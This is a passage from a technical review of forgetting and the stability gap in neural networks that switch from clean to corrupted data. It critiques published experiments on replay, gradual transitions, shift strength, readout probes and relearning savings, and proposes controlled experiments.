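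Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, checked the path directly. Their agents learned to balance a pole by trial and error. At each stage, the agent received the same four measurements in a different encoding, while the physics and rewards stayed the same. It also continued to practise all earlier stages. Performance on earlier stages dipped with all four learning algorithms. For two of them, agents with weights on the straight line between the saved networks performed nearly as well as those networks, even though performance fell sharply during training. For the other two, performance also fell along the line. A simple path that avoids most of the drop therefore exists in some cases, but perhaps not in all.

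Finding such a route during training is harder. Hess and colleagues combined replay with a method that removes the part of each step that conflicts with old data, but they found no clear and consistent benefit. *STABLE* (2026) describes an optimiser that pulls the weights back more strongly after a switch and retains more old knowledge than Adam does.

Momentum may push the weights off the path. Many optimisers add a share of the previous step to each new one, and at the common setting of 0.9, a run of identical gradients builds up to a step ten times as long. This speeds up training but can overshoot when the data change. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, compared three common optimisers, again with all old data in training:

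| Normalised gap | Rotated digits | Small photographs, changing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 5.3% | 24.3% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 11.7% | 23.2% |
| Adam | 9.2% | 25.6% |

Momentum more than doubled the gap on the digits. On the photographs, the optimisers differed by less than the variation between runs, so momentum can't be the general cause. Plain gradient descent ended with slightly lower average accuracy on both datasets.

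A stability gap can occur without a shift in the data. Kamath (2024), in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, found one when every stage came from the same distribution and all old data remained in training. Examples that the network has not yet fitted seem to be enough to cause it. An unshifted control should therefore receive fresh clean images when the other network receives corrupted ones. If the control only continues with familiar images, the whole dip will appear to come from corruption.

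### The part played by the readout

Łapacz and colleagues asked which part of the network causes the gap. They trained image networks with replay on new categories at each stage, then classified the test images in two ways. The first used the network's readout, the last layer, which turns features into an answer. The second averaged the features of the training images in each category and assigned each test image to the category with the nearest average. Both used the same features, so any difference in the results came from the classifier.

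| Normalised gap | Ordinary readout | Nearest category average |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 stages | 54.0% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 stages | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet subset, 5 stages | 61.6% | 28.8% |
| ImageNet subset, 10 stages | 49.2% | 12.1% |

They conclude that the readout is the main source of the gap. But they calculated the averages in this table from all the training images so far, and updated them as the features changed. The ordinary readout had neither advantage. A large gap could mean that the readout's own weights changed for the worse, or that the features changed and the readout didn't adjust enough to match them. In either case, the features still separated the old categories fairly well. This illustrates a point in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) that accuracy at a single moment can't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. The averages also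 outperformed the ordinary readout in a realistic version that used only stored images for the old categories, with a gap of 23.9% on CIFAR-100 in five stages.

The result may not carry over to corrupted images. New categories need new outputs, which compete with the old ones in the readout, whereas corruption leaves the categories unchanged. Kalb and Beyerer's work on weather suggests that early layers matter more for corrupted images. Łapacz and colleagues also tested only once per pass through the training data, so they probably missed the fastest drops in performance.

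### Phasing in the new data

If the first updates after a switch do so much damage, a gentler start should help. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, replace the sudden switch with a gradual change in the training objective:

L = (1 − α) L_old + α L_new

Here α rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of steps, so the network trains almost entirely on the old objective at first and only on the new one by the end.

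Patil and colleagues tested how a gradual switch affects the stability gap, using CIFAR-10 and introducing two of its ten categories at a time. In their version, old examples permanently kept some weight as replay. Accuracy on the earlier categories fell much less after each switch than it did with an abrupt change.

They also took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and trained it further on another collection of images, such as sketches or paintings. After an abrupt switch, the network quickly lost much of its ImageNet accuracy. Smoothing the switch over only the first 5%, 10% or 25% of the further training preserved much of the accuracy lost in the abrupt switch, even though the network then trained on the new collection alone, so smoothing did more than reduce a temporary drop.

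The smoothed network trained on ImageNet photographs after the switch and the other network did not, so this doesn't prove that gradualness was responsible. Ordinary replay at a constant half weight, used for the same share of training and then removed, is a better comparison. It gives the old data the same total weight as smoothing, because a line from 1 to 0 averages one half. Smoothing gave higher accuracy on the new collection, so the gradual schedule helped the network learn, but this is weaker evidence that the schedule prevents forgetting.

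Another experiment suggests that small early steps can be enough. Patil and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the pixels in a new order at each stage and the labels unchanged. Smoothing improved accuracy on the new stages, but so did raising the weight of the new data from zero without any old data, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate slowly. Smoothing for too long made the results worse.

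Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that abrupt changes make networks lose more of their ability to learn new tasks than gradual ones do. This loss is different from forgetting, since a network can keep that ability and still forget its old tasks.

### Smoother transitions with more measured forgetting

In *DRIFT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a result that seems to contradict that of Patil and colleagues. Sun and colleagues trained networks to classify items in a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and added two new categories at each stage. They also varied how much neighbouring stages overlapped. Nearly every batch came mostly from one stage when the transitions were sharp, while a typical batch mixed several stages when they were smooth.

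| | Average accuracy, sharp → smooth | Forgetting, sharp → smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Citation graph, no protection | 10.6% → 21.9% | 57.1 → 60.5 points |
| Citation graph, replay | 23.8% → 27.8% | 37.6 → 48.0 points |
| Citation graph, A-GEM | 21.1% → 29.9% | 38.4 → 53.9 points |
| Wikipedia graph, no protection | 36.7% → 49.1% | 36.3 → 8.0 points |
| Wikipedia graph, replay | 44.2% → 48.6% | 23.1 → 6.4 points |

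(A-GEM adjusts any step that would raise the error on stored examples. Average accuracy covers all categories throughout training.)

On the citation graph, smoother transitions improved accuracy during training but increased forgetting for most methods. Sun and colleagues suggest that mixed batches act as a kind of replay but weaken the training signal for each stage, which makes old knowledge harder to preserve.

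Their result could have a simpler explanation, because they measure forgetting from the peak accuracy on each stage, as Chaudhry and colleagues do. Suppose accuracy on a group of papers peaks at 50% and ends at 12% with sharp transitions, but peaks at 70% and ends at 22% with smooth ones. Measured forgetting rises from 38 to 48 points, even though the network ends up more accurate on those papers. Comparing the final accuracy under each kind of transition would show whether this happened.

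Smoother transitions sharply reduced forgetting on the Wikipedia graph, so they do not always increase it. Sun and colleagues think the difference comes from the graph's structure, in which neighbouring items seldom share a label.

The two groups' findings are therefore compatible. A gradual change can make the drop after a switch smaller while also raising the peak from which Sun and colleagues measure forgetting. Patil and colleagues also deliberately kept old examples in training, while Sun and colleagues' networks were trained on old categories only as often as the overlap and any replay memory allowed.

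### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A gradual change usually gives the network more clean images, fewer corrupted ones and smaller early steps on the new data. Any of these could reduce the drop. The one-weight model of noisy inputs, with s = 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, shows how misleading this can be. In the gradual version, the share of noisy data rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 20 steps, which amounts to 10 steps of noisy data in total. All three versions then continue on noisy data alone. The clean error, as a multiple of w\*², is:

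| Steps since the start | Sudden switch at the start | Sudden switch after 10 clean steps | Gradual change over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.244 | 0.199 | 0.170 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

After 20 steps, the gradual change does much better than an immediate switch, but its advantage is less than half as large when compared with the middle column, where the model has seen the same amounts of clean and noisy data. After 100 steps, the advantage is gone, because a gradual change only delays the model's move to the best weight for noisy data.

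In the model of overlapping inputs, by contrast, a long enough mixed phase works like joint training and removes the error on both inputs. Later training on the new data alone changes nothing, because no error remains to correct. A gradual change can therefore prevent forgetting permanently in this model, but so can an abrupt switch to a fixed mixture of old and new data.

The network's internal organisation may also matter. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained small networks to change the slope of a V-shaped curve, using data from only one side. Networks built by hand to treat both sides as one symmetric pattern forgot less when the change came in small steps. Ordinarily trained networks, which lacked this built-in symmetry, did not benefit from the smaller steps.

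A fair test of whether suddenness matters for corrupted images could train two copies of the same network on the same 1,000 batches' worth of images. One copy would train on 500 clean batches and then 500 corrupted ones, while the other would receive the same images with the corrupted share rising steadily. Both would use the same learning rates and then train on corrupted images alone until their accuracy on clean images levelled off. Testing both copies equally often on the same clean images, and measuring every drop from their shared starting accuracy, would show separately whether the gradual change makes the dip shallower and whether it reduces the lasting loss.

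## How the drop varies with the strength of the shift

Stronger shifts caused more forgetting in the face and tissue networks of Babendererde and colleagues, whose data were corrupted to varying degrees, and in the networks that De Lange and colleagues trained on rotated digits. In some other experiments, forgetting was worst when the new data were moderately different from the old, and milder when they were very different. These results are easier to reconcile if we compare what each experiment varied and how it measured the strength of the shift.

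### What a strength scale measures

Severity levels are only ranks. They aren't evenly spaced, and the same level can mean different strengths for different types of corruption. Within one type, they can show whether a curve rises or peaks in the middle, because stretching or squeezing parts of the axis changes neither. They can't show whether the curve gets steeper, because that depends on the spacing between levels.

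Even with physical units, the shape of the curve can depend on which of several reasonable measures the axis shows. In the one-weight model of noisy inputs, the clean error rises fastest at s = 1 if the axis shows the standard deviation of the noise, and at about s = 0.7 if it shows the variance. If the axis shows the noise's share of the total variance, the curve gets steeper all the way to the end. The tissue network's steepening curve may also depend on the choice of scale, which for most corruptions was the area covered by dirt or cells.

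A researcher can also keep the corruption fixed and vary the share of corrupted images. This is closer to an experiment on replay, since any share below 100% leaves clean images in training. Going from 90% to 100% removes the last clean images, so it may affect the drop much more than going from 50% to 60%.

### Distances between datasets

Researchers can measure how far apart two sets of images are instead of setting the strength of the shift themselves. In *DARDA*, Rifat, Ashdown and Restuccia (2024) built a system around such a measurement for drones and other small devices that may run into fog or snow without warning. The system makes two smaller copies of each image from different pixels and estimates what it must subtract from one copy to get the other. Neighbouring pixels in a clean image are usually similar, so most of what it subtracts is corruption. The system then converts this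 difference into a point in a space where similar corruptions lie close together, and loads a stored set of layers trained for the nearest known corruption.

This distance allows comparisons between fog and noise, which severity levels don't. But DARDA adapts during use, without correct labels, and Rifat and colleagues point out that such systems accumulate errors because they lack supervision. If such a system lost more clean accuracy after harsher corruption, the cause could be these accumulated errors rather than forgetting.

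Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, tested directly whether the distance between datasets predicts forgetting. They took vision transformers already able to classify ImageNet photographs, trained each one for ten passes over a related collection of images, and tested it on ImageNet again. They measured distance by optimal transport, which finds the least total movement needed to move the points of one dataset onto those of another. The points can be raw pixel values or the features a network computes just before its last layer.

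One of their networks started at 79.2% on ImageNet. The two distances in the table are in different units:

| Further training on | Distance in features | Distance in pixels | ImageNet accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs chosen to match ImageNet) | 1.18 | 0.53 | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 1.59 | 1.50 | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that image networks find hard) | 1.66 | 0.49 | 72.9% |
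| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 1.67 | 0.72 | 69.8% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 1.89 | 0.48 | 74.4% |

The correlation between feature distance and final accuracy was −0.64 for this network, and between −0.67 and −0.77 for three others pretrained on larger datasets. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the distance predicts the drop.

The evidence for this is thin. With only five datasets, unrelated numbers would give a correlation as strong as −0.64, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. For the network in the table, the result also depends almost entirely on ImageNet-V2, the closest and least harmful dataset. Without it, the correlation is about +0.07. Distance in pixels is no better at predicting the damage, with a correlation of about +0.1 across all five datasets. Sketches are by far the furthest from photographs in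 pixels, yet they did the second-least damage.

The datasets also differ in how many categories they cover, which neither distance measures separately. ImageNet-A covers only 200 of the 1,000 categories, while ImageNet-Sketch covers all of them. Training on ImageNet-A therefore does nothing to preserve a network's ability to predict the other 800, which may explain some of the extra forgetting.

Hwang and colleagues left ImageNet-C out of this analysis because it mixes so many corruptions and severities, but they did train a network on it. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs then rose to 99.8%. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the photographs in the clean test set, so the network had trained on the images it was tested on, and the rise doesn't show that corruption helps.

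ImageNet-V2 is a fairer test because its photographs are new to the network. Accuracy on them fell from 66.4% to 61.1% after training on ImageNet-C. When the same network trained on the clean originals instead, it scored 66.9%, so the corruption seems to have lowered accuracy by nearly 6 points. The comparison isn't exact, because ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted copies of each photograph and training on it probably involved many more updates. The experiment also used only one mixture of corruption strengths, so it can't show how the drop varies with strength.

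### Noise from zero to total

*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* covers the whole range of shift strengths, although its training data did not change partway through. The networks trained from scratch on small greyscale images in which each pixel had a probability p of changing to a random shade, so p = 0 gave clean images and p = 1 gave pure noise. The test images were always clean.

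| Share of random pixels in training | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| 75% | about 80% to 90% on digits; 70% to 80% on clothing and on Japanese characters |
| 80% | about 70% or more on all three |
| close to 100% | falls to 10%, the same as guessing |

Accuracy on clean images therefore stays well above chance over most of the scale and collapses near the end. This happens because the noise differs from image to image, so when a network combines thousands of noisy threes, most of the noise cancels out and the faint trace of the digit they share remains. The paper proves that, in the limit of very wide networks and very heavy noise, a network chooses the category whose average training image (the centroid of the title) is most similar to the test image. Real networks of moderate width followed this rule closely once noise had replaced more than about 90% of the pixels.

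The proof also gives an estimate of how clearly the right category stands out from the noise:

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ (1 − p)² × d × N / C

Here d is the number of pixels, N the number of training images and C the number of categories. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 halves 1 − p, which cuts the ratio to a quarter. Four times as many training images would offset this. The researchers tested how the ratio depends on d and N, using digits with 97% random pixels, and found that it grew almost exactly in proportion to d × N.

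The strength at which corrupted images stop being useful depends on the amount of data. Performance should collapse at a lower noise level for a clinic with a few hundred scans than for a hospital with a million. Two experiments with the same corruption but different amounts of data can therefore produce curves of different shapes.

The same networks were also tested on noisy images. At each level of test noise, networks trained on about equally noisy images did best, so clean training was best for clean tests. But whatever the noise in training, the networks did better on clean test images than on noisy ones. A network can therefore lose accuracy on clean images and still be more accurate on them than on the images it trains on.

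Because these networks started from scratch, their losses are not forgetting. They provide the corrupted-only baseline across the whole range of strengths.

### A peak at moderate differences

Ramasesh and colleagues found a different pattern when they varied the new task gradually. They first trained a network to tell two kinds of animal apart, or two kinds of object, with a third category called "other" for everything else. The second task used blends of old and new examples:

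image = λ × new image + (1 − λ) × old image

label = λ × new label + (1 − λ) × old label

At λ = 0 the second task is the same as the first, and at λ = 1 it is entirely new. The network forgot the most at intermediate values of λ.

To explain the peak, they simplified the network by assuming that its features stay frozen after the first task and only the last layer changes. A training step on a new image then changes the answer to an old image by an amount proportional to

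learning rate × overlap between the two images' features × error on the new image

Similar images cause few errors, and very different images have little overlap. The same trade-off produces the peak at 45° in the model of two overlapping inputs.

Forgetting depends on how much the features for the old and new tasks overlap, and those features depend on what the network has had to learn. Ramasesh and colleagues showed this with two experiments whose results at first seemed contradictory. In the first, a network that had learned to tell two animals apart forgot less when the next task used two other animals than when it used two objects. In the second, a network learned two animals and two objects together, and when it was then trained on two new objects, it forgot the old objects more than the old animals. The first network had never needed to represent animals and objects differently, so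 its features for the new objects overlapped with those for the animals. The second network had already learned to separate the two groups.

The researchers then varied the overlap between the two tasks' features directly. They trained a simplified network to tell cars from planes and then cats from horses, rotating the second task's features away from the first's. Large rotations reduced forgetting. With no overlap, the network's answers on the first task stayed constant even though the last layer's weights changed a great deal.

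Adding the "other" category also reduced forgetting in several cases, presumably because it trained the network to represent unfamiliar images differently. The blending experiment included this category from the start, unlike an ordinary classifier, and that may have helped produce the falling side of the curve.

### Two teachers and one student

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) studied the same question with equations in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*. A small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network on random inputs. At the switch, a second teacher replaces the first. The input distribution stays the same, so only the correct outputs change.

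In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. The similarity V between the teachers is the cosine of the angle between their weights, so V = 1 means identical weights and V = 0 means weights at right angles. The student keeps its hidden units but gets a new output layer for the second teacher. Lee and colleagues derived equations that predict the student's error throughout training for very large inputs, and simulations with 10,000 input values closely matched these predictions. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate values of V.

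They suggest that the student can give each teacher its own hidden unit when the teachers are unrelated, but that this is harder when they are partly alike. The spare unit matters because a student with only one unit can't separate the teachers this way. If the teachers and the student are all single linear units and the student learns the second teacher perfectly, its error on the first teacher, measured as half the average squared difference, is 1 − V. This error rises steadily from 0 for identical teachers to 1 for unrelated ones, with no peak in between.

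The amount of forgetting also depends on when the student is tested. With identical teachers, the student forgot quickly at first and then recovered, probably because its new output layer started with random weights. In students built from rectified linear units, which many image networks use, the peak soon disappeared, and more similar teachers then always caused less forgetting. The peak may therefore be temporary in some networks. Lee and colleagues also found that the early burst of forgetting was not greatest for very similar teachers if the switch came before the student had mastered the first teacher's task.

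They did find a peak in forgetting on real images, using a network with eight hidden units. The network first learned to tell T-shirts from high heels, then trained on blends of these with long-sleeved shirts and trainers. Forgetting was worst when the blend was about half and half, as in the experiment of Ramasesh and colleagues, but the labels were again blended along with the images.

Another of their experiments, with much wider networks, is closer to corruption. It separately varied the features that the two teachers used and the readouts that turned those features into answers. Telling odd digits from even ones and then small digits from large ones could use the same features with different readouts, whereas counting blue squares and then red circles needs different features but could use the same readout. Corruption is more like the counting example, since the network may need different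 features to reach the same answers.

Even when the readouts matched, the maximum forgetting during training was greatest at intermediate feature similarity and lowest for unrelated features. By the end of training, however, identical teachers caused the least forgetting. Unlike a classifier that moves from clean to corrupted images, these students had a separate output layer for each teacher and saw the same kind of input throughout.

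### No consistent pattern in a maze

In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) looked for either pattern in a different setting and found neither. Her agent learned by trial and error to cross a network of paths from west to east in as few steps as possible. It trained for 2,500 attempts on one map and 2,500 on an altered version, then returned to the first. She ran 100 trials at each of three map sizes. Forgetting varied widely, and she found no statistically significant effect of similarity alone.

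On the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar maps, lower for moderately similar ones, and higher again as similarity decreased further. But few pairs of maps were very similar or very different, so the averages at both ends are unreliable.

The experiment is weak evidence about neural networks. The agent stored what it learned in a table with a separate entry for each place and action, so it had no shared features. Graham also counted any change in the number of steps as forgetting, even an improvement. Since the agent chose its steps partly at random during the test, a perfectly remembered map would look partly forgotten by chance.

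### Large forgetting after a tiny shift

In *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, Guo, Chen and Yu (2023) present stronger evidence against any simple curve. They taught a network the ten handwritten digits one at a time, using a method that limits each update to directions that should not disturb earlier learning. In 90% of the training images of threes, they set four of the 784 pixels, in the bottom right corner, to a faint grey (32 on a scale of 255), a change a person would easily miss. They then tested the network on ordinary threes.

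| Threes in training | Accuracy just after learning the threes | Accuracy after all ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 89.3% |
| 90% with the grey patch | 92.9% | 51.9% |

The patch did little harm at first, but the network lost about 41 points of accuracy as it learned the later digits, compared with 10 points in the control. Accuracy on the other digits was almost the same in both cases. When a network learned all ten digits together, the patch made hardly any difference, even at twice the brightness.

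Guo and colleagues suggest that the network came to rely on the patch to recognize threes, so the method protected the patch and left the digit's shape exposed to later changes. A second version of the experiment, which replaced the patch with small changes calculated to mislead the network, fits this explanation. Accuracy on ordinary threes fell from 88.6% to 50.6% when the network learned the fives, and from 37.9% to 24.8% when it learned the eights. The researchers found that fives and eights shared more features with ordinary threes than the other digits did.

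The same explanation accounts for two other results. A method that keeps separate parts of the network for separate tasks showed no extra forgetting on small colour photographs. When the network first learned an extra category made of random noise, its final accuracy on threes was 85.2% with the patch and 86.3% without it. Like the "other" category of Ramasesh and colleagues, the noise category trained the network to recognise what did not belong to any digit.

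In this experiment, stronger shifts caused more damage. Final accuracy was 51.9%, 44.6% and 39.6% with patches of 4, 9 and 16 pixels, and doubling the brightness of the four-pixel patch lowered it to 37.3%. Raising the share of marked threes barely changed accuracy until the share became high, as one would expect if a modest number of unmarked threes is enough to keep the model using the digit's shape.

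The threes carried the patch from the beginning, and the later training data were clean images of other digits. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much a classifier trained on clean images would forget after a switch to images with a faint patch. It shows, however, that the number of altered pixels is a poor measure of a shift's strength. A faint patch that appears on only one category can matter more than heavy noise on all of them, because the network can use the patch as a shortcut to the right answer.

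### What separates the cases

| Experiment | What changed | Help in telling old from new | Effect of a greater difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted faces and tissue | inputs | none | more forgetting |
| Rotated digits | inputs | none, but old images stayed in training | more forgetting |
| Noisy images, trained from scratch | inputs, with no switch | none | lower clean accuracy |
| Collections related to ImageNet | inputs, and sometimes the range of categories | none | slightly more forgetting, mainly because of one dataset |
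| Blended images | inputs and answers | an "other" category | most forgetting in the middle |
| Two teachers | answers | separate output layers | most forgetting in the middle, at least for a time |
| Altered maps | routes | none | no clear pattern |
| Threes with a patch | inputs of one category | none in the main experiment | more forgetting, starting from a high level |

The peaks appeared when the shift changed the labels. At λ = 0.5, an image that still shows a cat at half strength usually has a label that is only half "cat", which contradicts what the network has learned about cats. A corrupted image keeps its full label, so mild corruption tends to support the network's old answer. This should reduce forgetting at the low end of the scale and perhaps in the middle.

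In the studies where forgetting peaked, the network also had some way to keep old and new data apart. Corruption can provide this too, because heavy noise is easy to recognise. At p = 1, an image contains no information about its category, so the best answer is that all categories are equally likely. A network that recognises pure noise could learn to give this answer only for noise and keep its answers on clean photographs, so its forgetting could fall near p = 1. Forgetting could keep rising in a network that doesn't separate the two, because it would become less certain about all images.

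None of the experiments with corrupted images of faces or tissue showed such a fall. But even their strongest corruptions left much of the image visible, so they may not have been strong enough to reach the point where the drop would peak. For corruptions of ordinary strength, the drop probably grows as the corruption gets stronger.

Training time can change the curve even if it doesn't create a peak. A network makes small errors on mildly corrupted images, so its weights change slowly, and a short run may end before most of the damage has occurred. A short experiment can therefore understate the harm from mild corruption relative to strong corruption. In the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.05, the clean error after five steps is 63 times as large for noise of s = 2 as for s = 0.5, but only 16 times as large after full training.

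### A sweep that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train one network on clean images until its accuracy levelled off, then make an identical copy for each strength of corruption. Random pixel replacement is a good choice of corruption because its strength, p, has a natural zero and maximum. Eleven copies could cover p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with a few more near 1, where the centroid study found the collapse. The copy at p = 0 would be the unshifted control.

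Every copy should receive the same photographs in the same order, with the same learning rate and number of updates. The photographs should be new to the network and separate from the clean test images, to avoid the problem with ImageNet-C. Training should continue until clean accuracy levels off in every copy, with frequent tests so that the researchers can plot the lowest and final accuracy separately against p. The experiment would need several random seeds, because the drops at mild strengths may be no larger than the variation between runs.

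The network should not use batch normalisation, at least in the main runs, because the running averages in batch normalisation could produce a rising curve by themselves. Networks trained from scratch at each value of p would provide the corrupted-only baseline.

Before the switch, the researchers could also measure the original network's error on each set of corrupted images and the overlap between clean and corrupted features. If the frozen-feature explanation applies to corruption, error multiplied by overlap should predict which copies forget fastest in the first updates. If overlap stays high under heavy noise, there is no reason to expect a peak.

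Two more sets of runs would test why the peaks occurred elsewhere. The first would add an "other" category to the clean training and change nothing else. If a peak appeared only in this set, the likely cause would be the ability to tell old from new. The second would keep the corrupted images but weaken their labels in proportion to p, much as the blending experiments did. A peak only in this set would make the change in the answers the likely cause. Repeating the whole sweep with blur, which removes fine detail without adding randomness, would then test whether the result for noise carries over.

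## How much of the loss is permanent

After training switches from clean to corrupted images, a network that misclassifies clean images may have lost what it learned from them, or it may still hold that knowledge but no longer use it to classify them. Its accuracy can be the same in both cases. If the knowledge remains, a small adjustment with a few clean images can make it usable again. Otherwise, the network has to relearn it. Training on corrupted images may also change a network so much that even long training on clean ones doesn't restore its accuracy.

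In Kalb and Beyerer's street-scene networks, recalculating the normalisation averages recovered part of the lost performance without changing the trained weights, which is a clear case of hidden knowledge. Researchers can test for hidden knowledge more generally by retraining only the readout, counting the steps the network needs to relearn the old data, or training it briefly on some old examples and testing it on others.

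### Retraining the readout

In the readout test, the researcher freezes every layer except the last, trains a new readout on clean images, and tests it on other clean images. The new readout is called a linear probe. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) uses it to define forgetting in the features:

representation forgetting = probe accuracy before the switch − probe accuracy after it

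If a network's own accuracy falls from 92% to 84% but the probe's falls only from 92% to 90%, a new readout can recover 6 of the 8 lost points.

Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, used probes, which are retrained readouts, to separate recoverable from permanent loss in a four-layer convolutional network. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 and then on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, ten at a time, with a separate readout for each group of ten. The original readouts quickly lost accuracy as training continued, but the retrained ones lost much less. Most of the loss therefore came from misalignment, meaning that the old readouts no longer fitted the features because later training had shifted them.

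Anthes and colleagues then used Procrustes alignment, which rotates, moves and uniformly rescales the later features to match the earlier ones as closely as possible. After this alignment, the old readouts recovered about half of what retraining recovered. The other half of the misalignment came from changes that distorted the arrangement of the features but left the categories separable. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also distinguishes misalignment from damage to the features themselves, which can fade or start to overlap.

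These experiments used new categories, and misalignment is probably smaller when the switch is to corrupted images. In the work of Anthes and colleagues, each old readout belonged to a finished task, so it was no longer trained as the features changed. A network that switches to corrupted images has a single readout, which continues to train along with the features. That readout should stay aligned with the features of corrupted images, and it will be misaligned with those of clean images only if the two sets of features differ.

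In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) found a larger gap between the network's own accuracy and the probe's when all tasks shared one readout. But even in their domain-incremental experiments, each task reused the same labels for different categories, so the readout had to replace its old answers. Blurring the images doesn't require this, because a blurred dog is still labelled a dog. Forgetting in the features was also large in these experiments, except in networks pretrained on ImageNet, where it was very small.

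Hidden knowledge may eventually fade. Lanzillotta and colleagues argue that, without replay, what remains of the old categories' features lies in directions that the new training doesn't use. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, then reduces the average of these features by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With the values they used for replay on CIFAR-100 (0.1 and 0.0001), the average would halve after about 69,000 steps. Their theory treats old images as if the network had never learned them. That assumption is doubtful for clean photographs when the training images are only mildly blurred.

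### What the probe leaves out

A retrained readout can make a network seem to remember more than it does, because features learned from other data may serve the old data too. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore compare the loss with what the network gained from the task in the first place:

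relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose the probe scores 70% before training on a task, 80% after it and 71% later, while the network's own readout scores 20%, 80% and 26% at the same points. The probe loses 9 points and the readout loses 54, but relative forgetting is 90% in both cases, because each loses 90% of what it gained from the task.

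Hess and colleagues trained a network on 19 groups of five categories in sequence and found that, except for the first few groups, its features lost nearly everything they had gained from a group, much as its outputs did. They also trained networks on the same sequence with one group left out. By the end, probes for the omitted group did almost as well on these networks as on the network trained on every group. Most of the apparent memory of the early groups was therefore knowledge that the network could also have gained from the other groups.

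This weakens the more optimistic reading of Anthes and colleagues' result. They showed that probe accuracy on a task stayed above its level before the network learned that task, and took this as evidence that task-specific information had survived. But training on later tasks may have improved the features in general, and ruling this out requires a comparison with a network that skipped the task.

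For corrupted images, the equivalent control is a network trained only on them, with its readout retrained on the same clean images. If this network also reaches 90%, the 90% in the example above is not evidence that anything from the clean training survived. The developer can still use the new readout from that example, since it works either way.

Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, offer a theory of representation forgetting. They measure how far a layer's features have changed after the best possible linear correction:

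D = min over T of the largest ‖h_old(x) − T h_new(x)‖

Here h_old(x) and h_new(x) are the layer's features for an old image x before and after further training, and T is any linear transformation. If D is close to zero, a new readout can include the correction and give nearly the same answers as the old one. Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on D that is proportional to

(ω² + ω) / (ω² + 1)

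where ω is the distance the previous layer's features have moved, divided by their original size. The limit rises at first, peaks when ω is about 2.4, and then settles about 17% below the peak.

Setting T to zero already makes D no larger than the old features, so D can't grow without limit in any network, and we can learn little from the levelling off alone. In more informative experiments, Kim and colleagues trained a network on 50 small groups of categories and probed the first group throughout. Forgetting grew over roughly the next ten groups and then stayed within a narrow range, with some information still left. It was greater and faster in later layers, and slower in wider networks. These experiments also used new categories, so the pattern across layers may differ for corrupted images.

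### Counting the steps to relearn

The relearning test goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found in the 1880s that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. For a network, the measure is

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps a comparable network needs to learn it for the first time)

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, applied it after an abrupt switch between languages, to simulate children who are adopted abroad and lose their first language. Their speech-recognition networks learned German, for example, and then trained only on French. After 4,000 steps, the original German decoder, which turns the network's internal features into text, predicted the next word piece correctly 25.9% of the time, compared with 25.4% when it received shuffled input instead of the real audio. The network therefore seemed to have lost German completely.

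When trained on German again, networks that had learned German and then French reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had learned English before French, so the benefit did not come only from having learned two languages. The benefit shrank most when the researchers swapped the four lowest layers between the German-then-French and French-only networks.

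The model retained some of what it had learned, but most of the training still had to be repeated. The loss also appeared total partly because the test paired an old decoder with an encoder that had since changed. The switch in training data changed the correct answers as well as the inputs, as happens when new categories are introduced.

Familiar words alone may speed up relearning, so savings are easy to overstate without a matched control. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught a language model invented facts and then trained it on about 3,000 others. The control facts combined the same names and answers in pairings the model had never seen. The model relearned the original pairings faster than it learned the controls, and it needed about 18% fewer updates than for facts it had never seen in any form. It had only partly forgotten the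 original facts before relearning them, so the 18% figure does not describe complete forgetting.

A network that returns to old data repeatedly needs less training to relearn it each time. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network retrained on its earlier tasks in every round. The amount of retraining it needed fell roughly as a power law, and forgetting of the first task had almost disappeared by the last few rounds. A model that returns to clean images whenever its camera is cleaned might benefit in the same way, although the experiment did not use corrupted images.

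### Brief training on old examples

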